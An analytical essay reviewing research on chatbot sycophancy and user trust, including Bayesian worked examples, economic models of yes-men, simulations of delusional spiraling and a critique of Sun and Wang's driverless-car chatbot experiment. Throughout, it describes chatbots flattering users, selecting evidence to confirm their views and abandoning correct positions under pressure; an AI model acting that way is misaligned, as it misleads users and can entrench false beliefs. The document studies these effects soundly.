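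In a similar experiment with 807 people, backing down raised a candidate's rated suitability to be a judge from 2.87 to 4.38 on a seven-point scale, and to be a politician from 3.33 to 4.18. The gain for politicians, though smaller, seems to conflict with the waffle phenomenon. The results may differ because these candidates had seen good evidence against their first position. They had claimed that indigenous families in Chile were refusing to sell their land to an electricity company because they wanted more money, and then watched a video in which one of the people concerned explained that the land was sacred.

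Someone checking a medical fact should care whether a chatbot responds sensibly to evidence, but someone who wants encouragement before a job interview may prefer it to sound sure. Confidence also makes a source more persuasive, whether or not the source is right. In an experiment by the psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues (1969), groups of six people named the colour of blue slides. Two members of each group were working with the researchers. When these two called every slide green, the others said "green" in about 8% of their answers, compared with about 1% when the two said it only two-thirds of the time.

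Moscovici concluded that a minority needs to be consistent to win others over. The minority in his experiment was plainly wrong, and he measured its influence on what people said, not whether they trusted it. His results therefore suggest that a chatbot with a consistent stance could be persuasive, but not that it would deserve to be. Students in Jones and Wong's experiment similarly followed an assistant that was consistently wrong.

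#### Why people refuse anyway

Three-quarters of the founders refused to back down, which is odd if backing down makes people look intelligent. They probably knew how backing down would make them look. John and colleagues asked 198 people to imagine changing their position after seeing contrary evidence, and the participants correctly predicted that others would think them more intelligent and less confident.

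The researchers think that embarrassment discourages people from changing their position. In their last experiment, 816 people took a position on the dispute in Chile, read an interview that contradicted it and decided whether to change. About 56% changed when one other person would see the decision, compared with 51% when 20 people would. Whether their pay depended on appearing intelligent or confident made no clear difference. In the experiment on judges and politicians, people also thought that candidates who had backed down were more embarrassed than those who had not.

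People may respect a person who admits a mistake partly because the admission is unpleasant, which suggests that the evidence was convincing. A chatbot can concede a point without that discomfort, and users who realise this may give it less credit.

### Facts and opinions

A pilot study in the appendix to the same paper tested whether people judge a reversal differently when the question asks for a fact rather than an opinion. The 645 participants read about a person who had said whether capital punishment deters crime. In the factual version, researchers asked the person to answer from the available evidence, then presented a study that contradicted the answer. In the opinion version, they asked for the person's own opinion, then revealed that another poll participant had given the opposite answer. The person either changed position or kept it. The table gives the average ratings from the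 645 participants, who took no part in the exchange.

| Rating of the person | Facts: backed down | Facts: did not | Opinions: backed down | Opinions: did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judgement | 4.72 | 3.81 | 3.74 | 4.60 |
| Intelligence | 4.29 | 3.93 | 3.65 | 4.53 |
| Likeability | 4.32 | 4.01 | 4.03 | 4.40 |

People who backed down were rated higher on all three measures when the question was factual and lower on all three when it was a matter of opinion. They seemed much less confident in both cases (3.17 against 5.65 overall). The results for good judgement held after the researchers controlled for participants' own views on capital punishment, so they do not merely reflect participants' pleasure at hearing someone agree with them.

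The two versions also differed in whether people had a reason to change their position. Those in the factual version had seen a study, while those in the opinion version had learned only that one stranger disagreed. Both versions concerned whether capital punishment deters crime, which is a question of fact however it is asked. The results may therefore reflect whether people had a reason to change at least as much as whether the question was presented as one of fact or opinion.

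Either reading suggests that onlookers would judge a chatbot poorly for changing its position when a user disagrees without giving a reason. For example, they would probably think less of one that agreed driverless cars are too dangerous just because a user said so. They might well admire the same change if the user had cited a crash investigation.

The opinion results agree with an older experiment by Cialdini, Braver and Lewis (1974). As John and colleagues describe it, onlookers watched one person try to change another's mind about a matter of taste, and judged those who resisted to be more intelligent than those who gave in. John and colleagues suggest that, with no facts to settle the matter, the conversation looked like a contest of wits, which the person who gave in had lost.

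According to their summary, resisting affected how competent a person seemed but not how warm, so it would matter more for cognitive trust than for affective trust. Their pilot study makes this less certain because likeability changed as well, but on opinions it changed by only 0.37 points, compared with 0.88 for intelligence.

### When the judge did the persuading

People tend to see a change of position differently when they brought it about themselves than when they only watched it happen. A chatbot's user is the one who persuades it, as when the woman in the earlier example says that driverless cars are dangerous and the chatbot comes to agree.

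Researchers usually cite the experiment by Cialdini, Braver and Lewis for its finding that persuaders, unlike onlookers, thought a person who gave in to them was more intelligent than one who resisted. This makes sense because persuaders generally believe their arguments are good and may take agreement as a sign of good sense. Lombardo, Weiss and Buchanan had already argued in 1972 that we find it rewarding when someone yields to us and like that person more for it. Both fit the gain-loss hypothesis, according to which winning someone over pleases us more than having their agreement from the start.

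People may also become more willing to listen to those they have persuaded. *On Being Influenced While Trying to Persuade* (Prislin, Boyle and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment by Cialdini, Green and Rusch (1992) in which people tried to persuade someone and then heard that person argue for a position on a new topic. They tended to accept the argument if the person had yielded to them, and to reject it if the person had resisted. Accepting someone's argument is closer to relying on them than the ratings used in most of these studies. If chatbot users do the same, a chatbot that gives way on driverless cars could more easily convince them of something else, including something false.

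The pattern was stronger for yielding than for resistance, which suggests that people agreed in return partly to make a good impression. Someone alone with a chatbot has less reason to try to make one, although people in the 1990s were polite even to computers.

Prislin and colleagues tested how success affects the persuader. In their experiment, 155 students each played a political candidate and argued for their positions on ten issues, one at a time, to three voters who were secretly following a script. For some students, all three voters disagreed on the first five issues, then two began to agree. Others saw the reverse, and the rest had either majority support or none throughout. The researchers filmed the students and measured their confidence from signs such as fidgeting and stumbling over words.

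Students whose voters came to support them grew more confident, from −0.14 to 0.37 on a scale where the average is about zero, while the confidence of students who never won anyone over fell from −0.09 to −0.54. Students who gained support also argued more effectively by the end, and those who lost it argued less effectively. This was not quite stance adaptation, because the voters changed their response to the candidate from one issue to another without taking back anything they had said. But it suggests that a chatbot that comes to agree with its users could make them surer of their opinions, and so less likely to wonder whether it had agreed too easily.

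Prislin and colleagues also describe a 2000 study in which persuaders whose listeners came to agree with them attached more importance to their own position and rejected a wider range of other positions. When listeners went from agreeing to disagreeing, persuaders became open to more positions and eventually moved away from their own.

The founders' competition resembles a chatbot conversation more closely than most of this research does, because the investors who raised objections also judged the founders' replies. They might have favoured founders who backed down because conceding a good point seemed intelligent, or because they liked having their advice taken. The follow-up experiment supports the first explanation, because its participants preferred the founder who accepted the objection even though they had not raised it themselves. But the objection in that experiment was correct, and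 an investor in the real competition who gave bad advice might have been just as pleased to see a founder take it.

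## What a reversal should tell a reasonable listener

People may think well of someone who gives in to them because they enjoy winning, but they can also reach that opinion through sound reasoning. A reversal is evidence about both whether the user is right and whether the adviser is a pleaser, meaning a source that gives way to almost anyone who objects. *Pander Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of sycophancy, similarly defines pandering as support for a factual claim that follows the user's apparent stance beyond any new evidence the user has supplied. Users who suspect that an adviser is a pleaser have less cognitive trust in it, because a pleaser's agreement is almost no evidence of who is right.

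### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the formula for using evidence to revise beliefs. You multiply the probability you gave each possibility beforehand by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescale the results so they add up to one.

Suppose the woman in the earlier example believes that driverless cars crashed more often in her city last year than the year before, and the chatbot says they did not. After reading its answer, she is still 70% sure she is right, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the chatbot is a pleaser. A pleaser concedes to 95% of objections, whoever is right. An honest adviser checks again, and concedes 60% of the time if she is right and 10% if she is wrong. (These numbers are invented, and real chatbots' rates of conceding vary widely.) She objects, and the chatbot concedes. The table shows how 10,000 such objections would turn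 out.

| Adviser | User | Conversations | Adviser gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleaser | Right | 2,100 | 1,995 |
| Pleaser | Wrong | 900 | 855 |
| Honest | Right | 4,900 | 2,940 |
| Honest | Wrong | 2,100 | 210 |

The chatbot gives way in 6,000 conversations. It is a pleaser in 2,850 of them, so the reversal should raise her estimate of the chance that it is a pleaser from 30% to about 48%, and she should trust it less. She is right in 4,935 of the 6,000, so her confidence in her own answer should rise from 70% to about 82%.

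The result depends on what she believed beforehand:

| User before the reversal | Chance of a pleaser afterwards | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 70% sure, 30% suspicion | 48% | 82% |
| 30% sure, 30% suspicion | 62% | 46% |
| 70% sure, no suspicion | 0% | 93% |
| 70% sure, certain of a pleaser | 100% | 70% |

A user who never suspects a pleaser treats the reversal as an honest adviser's judgment, while one who is certain of a pleaser learns nothing from it. Confident users have more reason to excuse a reversal, as the first two rows show. If q is the user's confidence, an honest adviser reverses with probability 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q), which is 45% for the confident user and 25% for the doubtful one. The doubtful user thinks an honest adviser is less likely to reverse, so a reversal makes her suspect a pleaser more. This difference might partly explain why persuaders, who are usually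 surer of their own arguments at the start, judge a reversal more kindly than onlookers do.

Even a user who was certain of being right should raise her estimate of the chance that the chatbot is a pleaser from 30% to 40% if it gives way, because honest advisers sometimes stick to a wrong answer and pleasers hardly ever do. If the chatbot holds its position, a user who was 70% sure of her answer should put the chance of a pleaser at only 4%, and her confidence in her answer should fall to 52%. In this example, a reasonable user always trusts the chatbot's honesty more if it keeps its position than if it gives way.

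Her suspicion should also grow with each reversal. If the chatbot gave way on two more unrelated questions about which she was equally sure, the chance that it is a pleaser would rise to 66% and then 80%. By the third reversal, its agreement would raise her confidence only from 70% to 75%. She could find out faster whether it is a pleaser by objecting to an answer she knows is correct. If it gave way, the chance would rise from 30% to 80%, and if it held firm, the chance would fall to about 2%.

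### Why agreement can look like knowledge

The worked example treats all honest advisers as equally skilled, but users also have to judge whether a source is well informed. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) studied this problem for news in *Media Bias and Reputation*. They assume that consumers reason by Bayes' rule but do not know how good a source is, and that media firms want a reputation for quality. They show that consumers rate a source more highly when its reports match what they already expected.

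Even a user with no vanity can reasonably trust a chatbot more when it agrees with her, because a good source is right more often than a poor one and her own opinion is her best guess about what is right. Suppose she is 70% sure of her opinion and thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good source, which is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 60% of the time. She should expect a good source to agree with her 66% of the time and a poor one 54%. Agreement therefore raises the chance that the chatbot is a good source from 50% to 55%, and disagreement lowers it to 42.5%. If she had no opinion either way, neither answer would change her estimate.

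Firms in the model respond by slanting their reports towards what their customers believe. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, a summary of the research, explains that a firm may hold back evidence it believes is true, and that the more its customers favour a position, the less likely it is to contradict that position. The bias can leave everyone worse off, including the customers. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when consumers get independent evidence about the truth. The experiment by Jones and Wong fits this prediction, since students were better at telling good assistants from bad ones once they learned the right answers.

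The argument implies that a reasonable user would trust a chatbot that agrees from the start more than one that changes its position to agree. The chatbot that changes has already lowered the user's estimate of its skill somewhat by disagreeing. Its later agreement can restore that estimate if the user believes it checked again, but agreement that only echoes the user is no evidence of what the chatbot knows.

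Something similar can happen between a worker and a supervisor. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a firm that has no objective measure of a worker's performance and relies on the supervisor's subjective evaluation. The firm has to reward good work, or the worker will make no effort. But the reward also gives the worker a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion, even if neither values flattery. A firm may therefore do better without incentive pay, because its workers then have no reason to hide what they think.

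Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms must choose between effort and honest reports from a worker. They show that a well-designed contract can get both. This matters for chatbots because developers train them on people's ratings, including ratings of answers those people can't check. A person rating such an answer is in much the same position as Prendergast's supervisor. Their result suggests that the problem is how the reward is designed, not rewarding performance as such, though a contract that works for an employee may have no equivalent in training.

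The wish to seem expert does not always lead to agreement, either. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a judge choosing between an expert and a quack. In equilibrium, where neither speaker could do better by changing strategy alone, the expert tells the truth and the quack need not pander. In a version with only one speaker, the quack may even lean against what the judge expects. A reasonable listener would therefore not treat every disagreement as a sign of expertise.

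### When a change of mind signals ability

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, consider a manager who makes a series of investment decisions about one project and wants to look like a fast learner. More capable managers get more precise information. Early on, a large change suggests that the manager has learned something important, so managers exaggerate what they have learned and change their investments too much. Later, a change mainly suggests that earlier decisions were wrong, so managers become unwilling to act on new information and change too little.

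*Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols* (Li, 2005) shows that admitting a mistake can also be a sign of ability. In its model, a consultant gives a company's owner a first and a final report on whether a project is good. A talented consultant's first impression is better than chance, while a mediocre consultant's is only a guess. Both know more by the final report, and everyone eventually learns whether the project was good.

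Suppose talented consultants are right 60% of the time at first and 90% later. Their honest reports will differ 42% of the time. Mediocre consultants' first report is a guess, so their honest reports would differ 50% of the time. Changing one's mind would then look slightly bad, so mediocre consultants are tempted to repeat their first report even when they have come to doubt it. If they do this in half of the cases where their impressions conflict, they change their reports only 25% of the time, and a change becomes a sign of talent.

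Repeating the first report is a gamble, because a consultant who proves right both times earns the most and one who proves wrong both times earns the least. Li finds that talented consultants have more faith in their new information, and are readier to follow it, when they also improve faster than mediocre ones. Li also finds that owners value changes of mind more when their decisions depend heavily on accurate reports. Someone asking a chatbot about a drug dose might therefore have more reason to respect a correction than someone asking a trivia question.

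But the advisers in both models change their minds because they receive new information, and a bare "Are you sure?" doesn't provide any. So the models give a listener no reason to admire a chatbot that changes its answer in response to that question.

### When the adviser chooses the evidence

A chatbot that gives way to a user usually also supplies facts and arguments, and a sycophantic one can choose those that support the user's view. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated how this could affect a perfectly rational user over 100 rounds of conversation. In each round, the user gives an opinion on a yes-or-no question and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks a true piece at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion, true or false.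 The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting.

When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the users who assumed it was impartial became at least 99% sure of something false. Other users, like the woman in the worked example, judged the question and the chatbot's sycophancy together. They reached false certainty much less often, but when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of its replies, they still did so more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the risk fell because these users quickly recognised a chatbot that nearly always pleased them.

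Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the danger for trusting users but did not remove it, since the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. For suspicious users, this truthful chatbot was more misleading than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues think selective truths leave fewer signs of sycophancy for a user to detect.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) make a related argument in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* and test it on people. In their model, the probability that a user states a hypothesis equals the user's degree of belief in it. An unbiased chatbot replies with examples drawn from the world, and the user gradually approaches the truth. A sycophantic chatbot replies with examples that would be likely if the user's hypothesis were true, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence.

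Suppose a user gives hypothesis A a 70% chance and hypothesis B 30%, and states each one that often. Suppose also that the chatbot's example supports the hypothesis she states 80% of the time. The example will then support A 62% of the time, raising her belief in A to about 90%, and support B 38% of the time, lowering her belief in A to about 37%. Weighted by how often they happen, these results still average 70%. Such users would be no closer to the truth on average, because the examples don't depend on which hypothesis is true. But each user's belief has changed, and a user who keeps receiving examples that fit the same hypothesis becomes more and more certain of it.

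#### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. They recruited 557 people online and asked them to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers increasing by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences.

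The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the chatbot. One chose even numbers that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12, and another chose even numbers that didn't fit it, such as 2-8-14. A third took sequences from a random list of even numbers, regardless of the guess. The fourth had no special instructions about which sequences to choose. The table gives the results for these four.

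| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences. They still grew more confident, while the random-sequence group lost most of its confidence. The ordinary chatbot's results were close to those of the chatbot that deliberately confirmed people's guesses. Among participants who never found the rule, the confirming chatbot raised confidence by 10.5 points, while the disconfirming one lowered it by 15.8.

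The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The researchers had predicted a difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots, but the difference they found could be due to chance. The ordinary chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one, but only narrowly on a one-sided test. Also, 16% of the people given random sequences dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those with the confirming chatbot. Even if all the dropouts in the random group had missed the rule, about a quarter of that group would still have found it.

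The fifth chatbot was told to praise participants' thinking but not which sequences to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so there is no sign that a complimentary tone made people do worse than they did with the ordinary chatbot. The confirming chatbot, by contrast, gave people no reason to question their guess. None of the chatbots changed its position, and the ratings measured participants' confidence in their own answers, not their trust in the chatbot. The experiment is therefore more relevant to whether users should trust a chatbot's agreement than to whether they do.

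#### Chatbots that agree but also inform

A larger experiment suggests that this harm may be less common in ordinary decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, including dividing money, choosing investments and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it.

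The conversations moved the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected them to move further apart. People also became slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot still supplied enough useful information to outweigh its bias. When they instructed it to be more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but choices were still no further apart than with no conversation.

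The two experiments differ in how much a reply could contain. In the rule game, each new sequence either fitted a person's guess or contradicted it. Advice on an investment can include a risk the user had overlooked, even if most of the advice is encouraging. Batista and Griffiths's model best describes a chatbot that supplies almost only information that fits the user's opinion, and a user who has no other way to check.

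### What the models leave out

The users in these models care only about the truth, but real users also enjoy approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants said they were more likely to use a chatbot again after a sycophantic conversation. A user could correctly conclude that a chatbot is a pleaser and discount everything it says about driverless cars, but still return because they enjoy its company, which would be affective trust without much cognitive trust.

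Affection can also make people tolerate sycophancy they have noticed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who wrote that sycophancy does people no good but that they begin to accept it out of loneliness. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. One believed he was trapped in a false universe, and the other believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

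Irritation can reduce trust in a chatbot whether it holds firm or changes its position to match the user's. By the arithmetic of the worked example, holding firm makes a chatbot look more honest and should make the user less sure of her own answer. But people who feel pressed to think differently often become annoyed and look for counter-arguments, a response psychologists call reactance. A user who responds this way may trust the chatbot less even though she has more reason to trust it. Other users are irritated when the chatbot agrees with them. In the study of sycophancy detection, some users limited their chatbot to practical tasks once they felt manipulated, and some stopped using AI for emotional matters.

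The worked example also assumes that the user notices the reversal. If she forgets that the chatbot first disagreed, she may take its agreement for an independent opinion and become more confident without becoming more suspicious. She is much more likely to overlook a reversal when the chatbot quietly drops the arguments she disliked than when it says "You're right, I was wrong." In the rule-discovery game, people who received only sequences that fitted their guesses had no reversal to notice.

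## The experiment that compared an adaptive with a consistent chatbot

Users can get irritated with a chatbot that keeps giving both sides, or suspicious of one that shifts towards their view. Sun and Wang designed their experiment to find out how these reactions affect trust. They had 224 American adults discuss driverless cars with a chatbot, for about six minutes on average, and then fill in a questionnaire. The chatbot either moved towards the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the four resulting versions.

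### How the four versions differed

The researchers wanted a topic that divides people, so that the adaptive chatbot would talk to users on both sides. They first asked 101 people about four topics. Opinions of driverless cars were the most evenly split, with 45% positive, 40% negative and 15% neutral. Opinions of social media were 65% negative and 20% positive.

All four versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and used the same reference material. Each began with a short overview of the benefits and concerns around driverless cars, then asked for the participant's opinion and reasons. If the participant supported driverless cars, the adaptive chatbot was instructed to respond by stressing only the benefits and playing down the concerns. If the participant was sceptical, it was instructed to discuss only the limitations and risks. The consistent chatbot was instructed to keep giving pros and cons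 whatever the participant thought.

The instructions for the complimentary tone called for warmth, encouragement and phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" Those for the neutral tone called for a concise, professional style without praise or emotion. In one sample conversation, a user says that people should stay in control of their cars, and the complimentary, adaptive chatbot calls this "such a brilliant perspective" and adds that research supports it. In another, the neutral, consistent chatbot answers an enthusiast with a list of obstacles and concludes that the evidence justifies neither rejecting the technology completely nor accepting it unconditionally.

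### Three reactions that might explain trust

Besides cognitive trust, affective trust and willingness to use the chatbot again, the questionnaire measured three reactions that might lead to them.

Sun and Wang measured reactance, the irritated resistance to pressure that the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966. They asked participants how irritated, angry, annoyed and disturbed they had felt, and whether they had looked for flaws in the chatbot's replies.

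Perceived authenticity is the impression that a speaker means what it says. Participants rated whether the replies felt artificial, whether they seemed insincere and whether the chatbot was pretending in order to please its users. The researchers then reversed the scores, so a high score means the chatbot seemed authentic.

Social presence is the sense of dealing with another person. Participants answered questions about it, such as whether there was a feeling of human contact.

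Sun and Wang expected adaptation to raise trust by lowering reactance, but also to reduce trust by making the chatbot seem less authentic. They expected compliments to raise trust by increasing social presence.

They tested these ideas with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate variable, here the person's reaction to the chatbot. The analysis estimates how much the chatbot's behaviour changes that reaction and how much trust differs with each point of the reaction, then multiplies the two. For example, if adaptation lowers reactance by 0.66 points, and each point of reactance goes with 0.38 points less cognitive trust, then adaptation raises cognitive trust by about 0.25 points through reactance, which is called an indirect effect.

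### What participants felt

Participants who talked to the adaptive chatbot reported less reactance, or annoyance, than those who talked to the consistent one (2.09 against 2.75). This difference was statistically significant (p = .004). A friendly tone had no significant effect on reactance.

Adaptation had no overall effect on how authentic the chatbot seemed, because its effect went in opposite directions for the two tones. The consistent chatbot seemed more authentic than the adaptive one when the tone was complimentary (4.03 against 3.55), but less authentic when the tone was neutral (3.71 against 4.09). This interaction between adaptation and tone was statistically significant (p = .033).

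The result for the complimentary chatbots fits research on ingratiation. Someone who praises everything you say and also comes to share all your opinions seems to be trying to please you. A professional tone gives less reason to suspect this. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Sun adds that people often recognise excessive flattery but find it much harder to detect a chatbot that adapts its opinions in a neutral tone.

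It is less obvious why the neutral chatbot seemed less authentic when it gave both sides, but the choice of questions may partly explain it. Participants answered three questions, including whether the replies felt artificial. A dry list of pros and cons may well feel artificial even to someone who doesn't think the chatbot is trying to please anyone. Sun and Wang combined the three answers into one score, so we can't tell from their results whether people found this chatbot insincere or only mechanical.

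### The route from these reactions to trust

The table gives the indirect effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Route | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation, through lower reactance | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.42) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.28) |
| Adaptation, through authenticity | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.06) |
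| Compliments, through social presence | 0.16 (0.03 to 0.32) | 0.27 (0.06 to 0.50) | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.36) |

Sun and Wang report that the effect through reactance is significant for all three kinds of trust, and they conclude that their hypothesis is supported. But their interval for affective trust includes zero, so the results support the hypothesis only for cognitive trust and willingness to use the chatbot again. The figures for affective trust are nearly identical in the first two rows, which may mean that someone copied them into the wrong place.

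Compliments raised affective trust more than other kinds of trust, which makes sense because a warm chatbot makes people feel more cared for than a dry one.

The researchers then found that the effect of adaptation through authenticity depended on tone for all three outcomes. The effect was lower with compliments than without them, by 0.16 points for cognitive trust (interval −0.37 to −0.01), 0.14 for affective trust, and 0.12 for willingness to use the chatbot again.

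These are small amounts on a seven-point scale. Compliments changed the effect of adaptation on authenticity by 0.86 points, from a gain of 0.38 to a loss of 0.48. If that change produced a difference of 0.16 points in cognitive trust, each point of authenticity raised trust by about 0.19 points. Through its effect on authenticity, adapting would then lower cognitive trust in a complimentary chatbot by about 0.09 points and raise it in a neutral one by about 0.07.

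### Whether the adaptive chatbot was trusted more

Sun and Wang conclude that complimentary chatbots lose trust when they adapt, while neutral ones gain it. They do not report a comparison of the four chatbots' trust ratings, which would be the most direct evidence. They give no average trust rating for any of the four groups and no test of whether adaptation raised or lowered trust overall, or did so differently for the two tones. They report instead how adaptation affected reactance and authenticity, and how these were related to trust.

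Adaptation can have an indirect effect on trust through reactance even if people trust both chatbots equally. For example, adaptation could make people less irritated, which would raise their trust by a quarter of a point, but also make them think the chatbot has nothing useful to tell them, which would lower it by the same amount.

The two routes that the researchers did measure don't clearly support their conclusion about complimentary chatbots either. Adaptation raised cognitive trust by 0.25 points through reactance and lowered trust in a complimentary chatbot by only about 0.09 through authenticity. If we simply add the two effects for each chatbot, adapting raises trust by about 0.16 points for a complimentary chatbot and about 0.32 for a neutral one. Compliments would then reduce the benefit of adapting but not eliminate it.

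That sum is rough because it assumes that adaptation lowered reactance equally in both tones and combines two estimates from separate analyses. The estimates may partly count the same effect, since people who find a chatbot insincere are probably also annoyed by it. No calculation from these figures can replace a direct comparison of the trust ratings.

The experiment also doesn't establish that irritation lowered trust. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots, so we can be fairly confident that the chatbots caused the differences in reactance and authenticity. But irritation itself was not randomly assigned, and participants reported it in the same questionnaire as their trust. Someone who trusted the chatbot for another reason, perhaps because it seemed well informed, may have been less irritated as a result.

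In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), people who discussed policy questions with a chatbot trusted it less when it was instructed to put accuracy before agreement than when the same model had no special instructions. Making the model more sycophantic than usual did not significantly raise trust. The accurate chatbot was also instructed to point out problems in the user's reasoning, so it probably challenged people more than a chatbot that only gives both sides.

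### A gradual drift, without a reversal

The adaptive chatbot in Sun and Wang's experiment never gave a verdict that it could later take back. In the sample conversations, it starts by saying that driverless cars have great potential but also raise significant challenges. If it then discusses only the challenges, it becomes one-sided without contradicting itself. Politicians who lose approval by changing position have usually gone from supporting something to opposing it, which is much easier to notice.

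*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie et al., 2025) describes language models that offer a stance or a counter-argument and then give it up under pressure, which it calls "stance drift" or "position collapse". The adaptive chatbot's behaviour was plainly drift. A chatbot that first told a user her city should allow driverless cars, and then agreed that the city should ban them, might arouse far more suspicion than the adaptive chatbot, even in a neutral tone.

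The consistent chatbot gave everyone both sides and didn't defend an opinion either. Each participant therefore heard objections to their own view. The enthusiast in the sample conversation, for example, heard about incomplete regulations, the cost of new infrastructure, lost jobs and public distrust. These objections may be why people found the chatbot irritating. A chatbot that argued for one side would contradict half of its users more strongly and please the other half, so we can't tell from the experiment how much people would trust it.

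Participants did not see a large difference between the two chatbots. When asked whether the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match theirs, they gave the adaptive version an average of 4.58 out of 7 and the consistent one 4.01. The midpoint is 4, so they were about neutral on whether the consistent chatbot had adapted to them, even though it had instructions never to do so. It acknowledged their points before giving the other side, which some may have taken for agreement.

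The adaptive chatbot did not always adapt. In the complimentary sample conversation, it tells a sceptic in its first reply that driverless cars have done well in safety tests and do not get tired or drunk. One participant with this version wrote that its answers "pleasantly countered my statements". With people who had no strong opinion, the two versions should have behaved much the same, since aligning with a balanced view means giving both sides. Two coders read 50 conversations to judge whether the chatbot had understood the participant's opinion. The researchers report how closely the coders agreed with each other, but not how often the chatbot was right.

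A weak contrast usually makes an experiment underestimate an effect, so the difference in reactance is more impressive. But with a weak contrast, participants may also have been reacting to how pleasant or one-sided the replies were, without noticing any change of stance. According to the University of Florida account, the chatbot's shifting opinions became much less noticeable without compliments. That would explain the results, but Sun and Wang don't separate the two tones when they report how much adaptation participants noticed for each stance.

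### What the complimentary tone contained

The instructions for the complimentary tone included the phrase "You're absolutely right!", which expresses agreement as much as praise. A chatbot that uses it and then lists arguments against the user's view is mixing praise with agreement, which the experiment was meant to separate. The phrase would make the complimentary, consistent chatbot more agreeable than its name suggests, and could be one reason why people thought it was adapting.

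Warmth, praise and enthusiasm can also affect trust differently. Rehani and colleagues found that people trusted chatbots less when they saw them as obsequious and more when they saw them as excited. The complimentary chatbot was meant to be both warm and full of praise, so these effects could have partly cancelled out. The researchers note that their neutral chatbot was also more formal, so they cannot say whether the compliments, the informality or both caused the results.

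In an earlier version of the paper, which reports the same number of participants, the two factors are called "sycophancy" and "friendliness", and the chatbot instructions are worded differently. The neutral, adaptive chatbot was told to "align with and compliment the user's inputs". "Compliment" may be a misspelling of "complement", but a language model could easily have taken it literally and praised the participants it was supposed to treat neutrally.

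Participants barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 on qualities such as being warm, friendly and complimentary, and the neutral ones 4.81. In a pretest with 98 other people, the gap had been much wider (5.22 against 4.52). It is surprising that such a small difference in perceived tone could reverse the effect of adaptation on authenticity.

### How strong the evidence for the interaction is

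The claim that tone decides whether adaptation helps or harms a chatbot depends on the interaction between tone and adaptation in the authenticity ratings. Sun and Wang report a partial eta squared of .02 for this interaction, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

Before the experiment, the researchers calculated that they would need at least 128 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of medium size. They measured size on a scale called f, where .25 counts as medium. An eta squared of .02 corresponds to

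f = √(.02 / .98) ≈ .14

which is a little over half as large. Detecting an effect this small with the same 80% chance takes about 390 people. With 224, the chance is only about 57%, so another team that repeated the experiment with the same number of people could easily find nothing, even if the interaction is real. Small studies that do find a significant result also tend to overestimate it, because an underestimate would not have been significant.

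The evidence for the interaction is also stronger than the evidence for either difference on its own. Sun and Wang describe the adaptive chatbot as less authentic with compliments and more authentic without them, but they do not report a separate test of each difference. Judging by the standard errors they give, a difference as large as 4.03 against 3.55 would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and one as large as 4.09 against 3.71 about 19% of the time. Neither would reach the usual 5% threshold. The data therefore suggest that adaptation affects authenticity differently in the two tones, but it is uncertain whether adaptation lowers authenticity with compliments, raises it without them, or does both.

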